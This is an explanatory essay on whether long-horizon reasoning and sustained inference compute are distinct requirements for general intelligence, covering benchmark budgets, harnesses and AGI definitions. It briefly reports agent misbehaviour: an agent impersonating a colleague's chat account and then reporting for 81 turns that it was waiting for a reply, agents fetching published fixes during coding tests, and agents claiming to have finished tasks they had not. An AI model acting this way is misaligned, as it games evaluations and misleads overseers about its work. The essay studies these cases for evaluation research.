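# Are sustained compute and long-horizon reasoning separate requirements for general intelligence, beyond top benchmark scores?

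## What does it mean for sustained reasoning to be a separate requirement?

General intelligence, as AI researchers use the phrase, is the ability to do well across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Researchers mostly track progress toward it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that many systems attempt under stated rules and are scored on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, puts leading systems at or above expert level on standardized tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

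Part of that complexity is length. A benchmark question may take a few minutes, but rewriting a payroll system takes a person weeks. During that time, they have to remember what they decided, judge whether the work is going well and fix what has gone wrong. One view is that general intelligence requires this ability on top of whatever benchmarks measure. Another is that models gain it as they get better at everything else. People can easily misunderstand one another in this debate because "long", "compute" and "separate" each have several meanings.

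### Tokens, agents and harnesses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a stretch of text, produces one more token, adds that token to the text and repeats. Its context window is the amount of text it can attend to at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The smallest context window among these models held 200,000 tokens.

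Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Inference-time compute is the computation the model uses on a task, and people usually measure it in tokens or dollars. A token budget caps the total number of tokens a system may read and write in one run. Budgets go into the millions partly because reading counts toward the total. A model that rereads 100,000 tokens of history at every step reads a million tokens in ten steps.

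*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent, roughly, as an AI that plans toward goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent inside a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and runs its work loop. When the history outgrows the context window, many harnesses compact it by having the model summarize the earlier steps and then replacing those steps with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction to let single runs go on for 5 to 30 million tokens, though no model had close to 30 million tokens in its context window at once.

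### What a peak score leaves out

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and a grader, such as a suite of software tests, checks what the trial produced. The outcome can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

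Models behave differently from one trial to the next, so the same agent can have several valid scores. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that passes a task 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42%.

A peak score is a single number, the best result a system has reached on a benchmark under any setup. It doesn't show how many attempts the system made or how large its token budget was. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, from the usual 64,000 tokens to five million, and success rose by about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, an even larger increase added almost nothing. When the token budget limits performance, a failure may show only that the run ended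 too soon. *More compute, more capability*, an account of this work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones until it had at least 30 million tokens. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

Feedback also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when they were told after each attempt whether they were right. Even the 9-point gain reflects lenient scoring, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced.

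The harness is the most disputed of these choices. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. Later evidence suggests that this claim is too strong. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three production harnesses and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also reran unchanged setups. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup. Large effects appeared only in particular pairings of model and harness. For example, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and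 led another harness by 14 points with a different model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) likewise reports that, across benchmarks, the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

Liu and Han's results may not carry over to longer tasks or other benchmarks. Most of their hard tasks would take a human one to four hours, and a harness has far more history to manage over several days. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, and reports 0.85 on one benchmark but 0.15, with a very wide margin of error, on a web-browsing one. Smaller details of the setup can matter as much. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

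### What people mean by "long"

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five different quantities that are each called a long horizon. They tend to rise together in tasks collected from real work, but they don't have to. The table gives an example for each, and the renames and the migration come from the paper.

| What is long | A case that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Number of actions needed | A hundred independent renames in a codebase: much to do, and no rename relies on another |
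| Number of milestones | Four unrelated repairs, each with its own test |
| Depth of dependency | A migration in which schema, storage, interface and client each build on the one before: few stages, all in one chain |
| Duration of the run | An agent that retries a failing command for an hour on a task that needs two commands |
| History visible to the model | Two equally long runs, of which only one has a harness that summarizes old steps |

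Duration is probably the most misleading of these. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

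Depth of dependency bears most directly on sustained reasoning. Here, a long-horizon task is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, so it cannot be split into independent short pieces. The hundred renames don't qualify, because an operator could divide them among a hundred short runs, and an agent that did them all in one run would not demonstrate sustained reasoning. A task with more stages also offers more chances for ordinary mistakes. One way to allow for this is Peng and colleagues' horizon residual, the log-ratio between the success predicted from separately tested stages and the success observed on the whole task. No fixed number of steps makes a task long. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that the length at which agents break down varies with the agent and the domain.

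Long-horizon reasoning is easily confused with long context and long-term memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats long-horizon as a property of the task, long-context as a property of the model, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. A model with a huge context window may still remember nothing from earlier sessions, and a model with a small window can continue a long task by working from a good summary. "Time horizon" is a separate term for the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a system has a stated chance of completing.

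### A resource and an ability

Sustained compute is a resource that an operator grants by setting a large budget. Any model can use it up, as the agent waiting for Alex Turner did on a small scale. Long-horizon reasoning is the ability to use that compute to make progress on one connected problem. A test at a low budget cannot show that a model lacks this ability, because the model needs enough compute to demonstrate it.

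The relevant evidence for sustained reasoning is a score that improves when a single run gets more tokens, on a task whose later steps depend on earlier ones. AISI recommends reporting the whole curve of score against token budget instead of a single number, but a rising curve alone doesn't show sustained reasoning. An operator can use the extra tokens for one long run or for many short runs in parallel, and parallel runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds even if none involves sustained work.

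Another question is whether sustained reasoning is an ability of the model or of the harness. Zhang and colleagues attribute error recovery and coherence over long runs to the harness, on the grounds that a model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness gives back to it. Chen and colleagues leave open how much belongs to each. The distinction may not matter for a claim about general intelligence if the claim concerns whole systems, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what to improve.

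### Three senses of "distinct requirement"

Here, a separate requirement is something that general intelligence needs but a system with top benchmark scores could still lack. The claim that sustained reasoning is a separate requirement can be conceptual, statistical or causal.

Sustained reasoning is a separate requirement in the conceptual sense if the definition of general intelligence names it. Deciding this requires reading the proposed definitions and judging whether they are good, because experiments cannot settle it.

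In the statistical sense, sustained reasoning is a separate requirement if, across many systems, the ability to use long runs varies separately from the ability that benchmarks measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them stand-ins for paid professional or agentic work. Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among scores. One factor dominated, and the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then withheld each work benchmark in turn and tried to predict it from the others. A three-factor summary predicted slightly better than a single index with linear methods, but slightly worse with tree-based methods. The three-factor summary also better predicted the other eight benchmarks, so whatever the single index missed was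 not specific to work. A single index can therefore leave out information even when the work benchmarks have no factor of their own.

In the causal sense, sustained reasoning is a separate requirement if improving it takes its own methods, such as training on long runs or better tools for keeping notes, and getting better at short problems is not enough. This can be true even when the statistical claim is false. Suppose every laboratory trains its models on both short problems and long runs, and spends more on both each year. The two abilities will then rise together across released models, and a factor analysis will find one factor, even though a laboratory that dropped the long-run training would soon see its models fall behind on sustained reasoning. The conceptual claim can also be true on its own, if the definition of general intelligence includes sustained work but ordinary progress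 is enough to produce it.

### Two invented models

A hypothetical example shows how the senses differ. Suppose models A and B take a test of short questions and then a suite of hard long-horizon tasks. They use the same harness, with one continuous run per task and no feedback on whether their answers are right.

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 90% | 90% |
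| Hard suite, 1 million tokens | 40% | 40% |
| Hard suite, 50 million tokens | 42% | 75% |

Increasing the budget fiftyfold raises A's score by 2 points, to 42%, and B's by 35 points, to 75%. A leaderboard with a cap of one million tokens would still show a tie, but a benchmark can register the difference if it allows enough tokens. The idea that sustained reasoning lies "beyond" benchmark scores is thus much more plausible for benchmarks with short questions and tight budgets than for benchmarks in general.

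Whether sustained reasoning is a separate requirement in the conceptual sense depends on how we define general intelligence, not on the results in the table. If general intelligence means breadth of knowledge and skill at short problems, A and B have an equal claim to it. If the definition includes finishing long, connected work, A falls well short of B, even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated across all other models.

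The pair is weak evidence that sustained reasoning is a separate requirement in the statistical sense. It shows that models with equal short scores can gain very different amounts from more compute. But 90% may be close to the ceiling of the short test, particularly if some of its questions are faulty, and then B could be stronger at everything without scoring higher. A better study would use dozens of models and a harder short test, and would check how well short scores predict the gain between one million and fifty million tokens.

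Whether sustained reasoning is a separate requirement in the causal sense depends on how B gained its 35 points. If its developers made B by training A further on long runs, and the short score didn't change, that is good evidence for a separate method. If A reaches 75% in a harness that keeps better notes, the problem was in the software around the model. If B is simply a larger model with more ordinary training, the table gives no reason to think a special method is needed.

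The condition of one continuous run matters because, without it, B's score could come from three short tries. Suppose each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success on every task, and a verifier (anything that checks an answer reliably) accepted any correct result. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 1 − 0.6³ of the time, or about 78%.

The nearest real parallel to the invented pair is in McFadyen and colleagues' results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early as the token budget grew, while later models generally kept improving toward the cap of ten million tokens. However, the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, and unlike the invented pair, the older and newer models did not start out equal. The newer models also solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably.

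## Do definitions of general intelligence require sustained work?

Testing the conceptual claim requires a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the best-known definitions measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing and learning efficiency did not, and those based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results illustrate the disagreement more than they measure it. The definitions also differ on whether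 AGI requires sustained work.

### Reward over time and efficiency of learning

The definition that comes closest to building in duration is an old one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. The agent's score is

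Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, with no time limit. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.

An example from Legg and Hutter shows why the time limit matters. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. A test that stopped at cycle 100 would rank the first agent higher. They considered giving less weight to later rewards, but any fixed discount rate sets a horizon past which rewards hardly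 count, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one, so they capped the total reward instead.

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and their definition does not list memory or planning as requirements. In their examples, an agent that remembers two steps scores higher than one that remembers a single step, and an agent that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In one example, set on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none, but sliding down earns sixteen times the reward for resting in the same cycle. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom.

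Endurance raises Legg and Hutter's intelligence score but isn't strictly necessary, because the score has no pass mark. Nobody can compute the score for a real model, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. The score also does not depend on sustained compute. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong", and note that we would not rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, needing fifty million tokens to solve a problem does not make a model less intelligent.

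Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagrees about efficiency, at least where information is concerned. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization ÷ (priors + experience)

where priors are what the system knew about the task at the start and experience is the relevant new information it received. Persistence earns nothing here. If one learner needs a hundred steps to absorb what another absorbed in ten, the extra steps go into the denominator and lower its score. Chollet also assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task blank, though he notes that the setup extends to lifelong learning. Some tasks need a working memory because their situations are connected, but the puzzles in his own benchmark, ARC, do not. Learning from feedback, on the other hand, belongs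 to the definition, since he counts the rule by which a system updates itself as one of its three components.

The contests built on the ARC-AGI benchmarks also cap the computing resources an entry may use. Chollet's formula has no term for computation, so the cap is a contest rule, not part of his definition. It keeps out compute-heavy brute-force search, but it also prevents an entry from showing that it would do better with a much longer run. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry of 2025 reached 24% on a private set of problems that people find easy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a version of Chollet's measure that accounts for the resources a system uses. It divides newly acquired competence by the data, energy and time used, among other things, and gives credit only while the system keeps itself viable. Under this measure, endurance means staying alive as an organism does,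 and a system that takes longer over its work scores lower.

### Comparison with people

Other definitions take human performance as the standard. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank systems by performance, which is how well a system does compared with skilled adults, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well. "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches earlier conceptions of AGI, means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They grade autonomy separately and discuss it as a matter of deployment. A system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody uses it.

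The ranking does not include task length, so duration matters only through the choice of tasks. "Most" tasks could mean most by number or most by hours. Suppose an office worker spends a 40-hour week answering 60 messages, at five minutes each, and working on one project for the other 35 hours. A system that can handle only the messages does 60 of the 61 tasks, or 98%, but only 5 of the 40 hours of work, or 12.5%. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, which is a reason to give the project more weight, but this criterion doesn't determine how much. They do require some self-monitoring, since a general system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for help.

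*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes memory. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of test data. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. Three of the ten concern memory: working memory, retrieval of stored knowledge, and long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Sample storage tasks include summarizing the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

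OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 on storage, although their overall scores were 27 and 57. Both scored 4 out of 10 on retrieving stored knowledge, earning no points for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

This battery includes no long projects. Its storage tasks involve a delay of days, but each takes only minutes to answer. Planning and adaptation are worth one point each, while speed is worth ten. The adaptation task, which involves working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each guess, is the closest the battery comes to testing self-correction, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues do connect memory with long work, however. They think that large context windows, which developers use to make up for missing storage, break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

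Adding up points also lets high scores in some areas hide a zero in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory can still earn 9 points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ordinary averages with geometric means, which multiply scores together so that one very low score sharply lowers the result. GPT-5's four working-memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 have an ordinary average of 43.8 and a geometric mean of 1.9. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the problem and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

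*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, gives the most detailed list of the ingredients of sustained reasoning. It describes ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. These include noticing and correcting errors, holding attention over time, maintaining goals, planning, and remembering to carry out an intended action at the right moment. Shane Legg, a co-author, had avoided this kind of list in his 2007 work with Hutter. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is weak in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For example, they say poor planning is likely to hurt performance on long-horizon tasks. But they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. A system might also pass a separate test of every ingredient and still fail to combine them over a week of work, so Burnell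 and colleagues consider tests of whole workflows a necessary complement.

### Valuable work and fixed durations

OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention duration, memory or self-correction, but a system would struggle to meet it without working for long periods, remembering what it had done and correcting itself, since many jobs involve long projects. These abilities aren't required in themselves, because if a company could split a job into short independent pieces for a system and get better results than its staff, the work would still count. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition from economic ones because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

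A few proposals specify a length of time. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires improvement over seven consecutive days at one level. The next level, which it labels "Baby AGI", sets a condition on project work over at least 30 days. But calendar time is a poor standard for machines, because a system that finishes a month's project in three days has done better than one that takes the full month, and an agent can run for 30 days while sitting idle.

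| Definition | Duration | Memory | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Part: reward counts without a time limit | Means | Means |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Absent | Means, within a task | Part, as learning from feedback |
| Levels of AGI | Means, if the chosen tasks are long | Means | Partly: knowing when to ask for help |
| Ten cognitive faculties | Absent, though sustained attention is part | Part | Part |
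| Well-educated adult | Absent | Part, worth 30 of 100 points | Nearly absent |
| Economically valuable work | Means | Means | Means |

### Part of intelligence, or a means to it?

The texts alone don't settle whether a good definition should include endurance. One position is that endurance is part of what general intelligence is. On this view, general intelligence covers the range of intellectual work people do, and much of that work consists of connected projects, such as a long proof or the payroll system mentioned earlier. A mind that can't finish such projects can't do a whole class of tasks, so it isn't general, however well it does on the rest.

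Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly hold in *Continual Learning in Transition* that a general intelligence has to operate in a changing world, so it must keep learning after deployment and carry memory between sessions. Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

On the opposing view, endurance is useful to a general mind but isn't part of what makes it general. An exact copy of a good mathematician that existed for only one hour would understand and reason as well as the original during that hour. It would fail to finish a long proof only because it ran out of time. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system has already acquired from how efficiently it is acquiring more. A deployed system that has stopped learning scores zero on the second but can still be intelligent.

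People also rely on notebooks, colleagues and institutions that outlast them. If this help doesn't count against people, then a relay of one-hour mathematicians who finish the proof by passing on a notebook should get credit too. Chollet accepts that pooling people over time, or giving them external resources, makes them more general, though only incrementally.

The short-lived copy is a good argument against requiring a long life, but a much weaker one against requiring long-horizon reasoning, because the copy would have kept making progress with more time. By contrast, Model A in the earlier invented example gained only two points from fifty times as many tokens, so its problem was not a lack of time. The relay argument has a similar limit, because each mathematician must understand the notes, judge how the proof is going and catch the previous one's mistakes. The relay still requires sustained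 reasoning, spread over several people, and it fails if they are bad at it.

The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a mind must supply its own memory, without help from notes or surrounding software. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying it must. They call large context windows and external search "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, and suggest that real long-term memory might involve continually adjusting the model's weights. Burnell and colleagues reject this requirement. They care how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, and would evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the components. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

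The disagreement matters in practice because some memory systems in the harness already persist across sessions and tasks, as Hou and colleagues describe. With such a system, a model that forgets everything between sessions could pass many of the storage tasks, but on the stricter view it would still have no long-term memory of its own.

The whole-system view seems fairer for definitions that compare AI with people, as long as it applies to both. Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants get the same tools as the AI. If a person and an AI system each get a notebook and the same connected project, and the AI fails where most people succeed, it falls short of human generality on that kind of work, wherever its memory is stored. A definition that covers the full range of human intellectual work therefore requires the ability to continue a connected project, but not one unbroken run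 or a memory inside the model.

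## How far does extra compute at run time raise performance?

If general intelligence includes finishing projects made of connected steps, it matters how much a longer run improves performance. Longer runs usually raise scores, but the gain varies widely between tasks. Part of it often comes from making more attempts rather than working longer on one.

### Ways to spend more compute

The simplest way to use extra compute at run time is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. To find 17 × 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408, using the written steps as scratch paper. A long proof works the same way over many more steps.

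Repeated sampling runs the model on the same problem several times from scratch. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 5% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, for twenty tries and 99.4% for a hundred. Real gains tend to be smaller, because success rates can vary widely between tasks even when they average 5%. Suppose the chance per try is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest. Twenty tries then solve about 44% of the tasks, and more tries can never solve more than half.

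The formula also assumes that something can recognize the right answer among the k tries. Voting removes that need by taking the most common answer, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of tries give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 15%, a vote over many tries almost always picks the right answer. If 40% are still right but 45% make the same mistake, the vote almost always picks that mistake.

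An accurate verifier can pick out a right answer even when right answers are rare. But if p is again 5% and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, only about half of the answers it accepts are right, however many the model generates.

A model can revise its work using feedback about what went wrong, such as a failed software test. Without feedback, it has to find its own mistakes. Several agents running at once may each attempt the whole problem, which is just repeated sampling, or they may divide it up and build on one another's results.

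Longer reasoning and revision can count as sustained reasoning because later work builds on earlier work. A team of agents that divides a problem can also count. Sampling, voting and selection by a verifier only add attempts. A rough test is to delete the system's work so far and let it start again with the remaining budget. If its chances of success don't fall, the deleted work was just another attempt.

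Several of these methods drew wide attention in 2024. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues studied repeated sampling, and Snell and colleagues compared extra run-time compute with a larger model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Snell and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and that a smaller model with more run-time compute could match a larger one. At that rate, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points of accuracy, so each further point takes more tokens than the last.

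### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

To test how far extra compute at run time raises performance, McFadyen and colleagues ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity tests, which together covered ten models.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made five runs per task without feedback and five in which it was told the score of each submission. After each submission, a message invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. A run ended when the token budget ran out, when the model kept submitting equivalent answers, or, in the feedback condition, when it submitted a fully correct answer.

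In the table, the usual budget is the upper end of what published evaluations allow. The last column compares one run at the full budget with ten fresh runs at a tenth of that budget each, where a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and largest tested (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from splitting it into ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
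| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of extra compute, because the usual budget was already close to the cap. The gain works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from the same research because it measured from a lower starting point of one million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, almost doubling the budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points,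 so scores had nearly leveled off by the end.

HealthBench shows most clearly how extra attempts differ from longer work. Every model's performance leveled off within 16,000 tokens, yet ten fresh runs succeeded far more often than one long run. Without feedback, every long run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, whereas a fresh run could produce a different and sometimes better one. This gain is not evidence of sustained reasoning, and a doctor could benefit from it only with a way to tell which of the ten answers was best.

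On FrontierMath, however, the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run. Opus 4.6 also did on TerminalBench. On average across models, ten short runs overtook one long run only at a total budget of 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench. With smaller budgets on FrontierMath, each short run had too few tokens, a tenth of the total, to get very far.

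This is the study's best evidence that some long runs do connected work that short runs can't replace. On all five benchmarks, the advantage of splitting the budget also tended to shrink in newer models. But the FrontierMath result is suggestive at most, because it rests on only twelve problems.

Feedback mattered less consistently. It clearly raised eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On TerminalBench, it mostly reduced the number of submissions needed. Models reached 90% of their total gain from resubmitting by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

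AISI concludes that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute, but McFadyen and colleagues' detailed results support this on only three of the six benchmarks where they compared model generations. Newer models gained clearly more points per tenfold increase in tokens on the cybersecurity challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the gain hardly changed with release date on the other three. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite.

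The strongest evidence that newer models gain more from extra run-time compute comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that many earlier models leveled off quickly because they lost track of where they were and recovered badly from failures. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. In AISI's tests, success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

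Longer simulated attacks gave similar results. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found two plateaus on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, seemed to reach the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, leveled off after completing most of the milestones. A plateau can therefore mean that a model can't get further or that it has little of the task left to complete.

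### Time horizons at two budgets

In July 2026, AISI measured how the token budget affects models' time horizons on its cybersecurity challenges, using horizons at an 80% chance of success. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

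The field also appeared to progress faster at the larger budget, where the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper. In its report on the analysis, the technology news site The Decoder (2026) gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

A fixed budget has this effect because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measured the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and this minimum rose with the time the task would take a skilled person. But the 14-hour estimate is probably less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI says that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeed so often on its suite that it can't calculate a horizon. It also says its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

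The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a horizon ten times as long takes much more than ten times the tokens. AISI's figures are consistent with this, since the horizon became only six or seven times as long with twenty times the tokens. At that rate, a tenfold longer horizon would take roughly 35 to 50 times the tokens.

How token use grows with task length is less clear. AISI describes the relationship between human time and tokens as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, which suggests that token use grows no faster than task length. But its rounded examples rise much faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. From one minute to one hour, time increases 60-fold and token use increases about a thousandfold. The exponent fits the examples better if it describes how human time grows with tokens, in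 which case token use grows at least as fast as task length.

A model can cost more to run without becoming a worse deal, according to *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The model may be taking on larger tasks, which a person would also charge more to do, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If a one-hour task costs $10 in tokens and a ten-hour task costs $100, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If the ten-hour task costs $400, the hourly cost has quadrupled. Only an increase relative to the cost of human work eventually makes a model too expensive to use, although falling token prices can postpone that point.

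### When longer reasoning hurts

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to show this. In one kind of task, the model has to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the question also contains irrelevant probabilities or Python code.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code distractions. When asked to reason more, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the mathematical version and improved on the code version. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the harm depends on the task as well as the model.

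Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first setup, they asked the model to reason more or less. In the second, they let it choose how long to reason, collected five answers per question and compared the shorter with the longer. The largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1, came from the second setup.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that this comparison doesn't control for the model getting confused on a particular attempt. A confused model may write more, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the error. The logic puzzle results fit this objection, because longer answers were generally less accurate when models chose their own length, but asking for more reasoning helped several models. The objection is much weaker against the Opus 4 results, because accuracy also fell when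 the experimenters asked for more reasoning.

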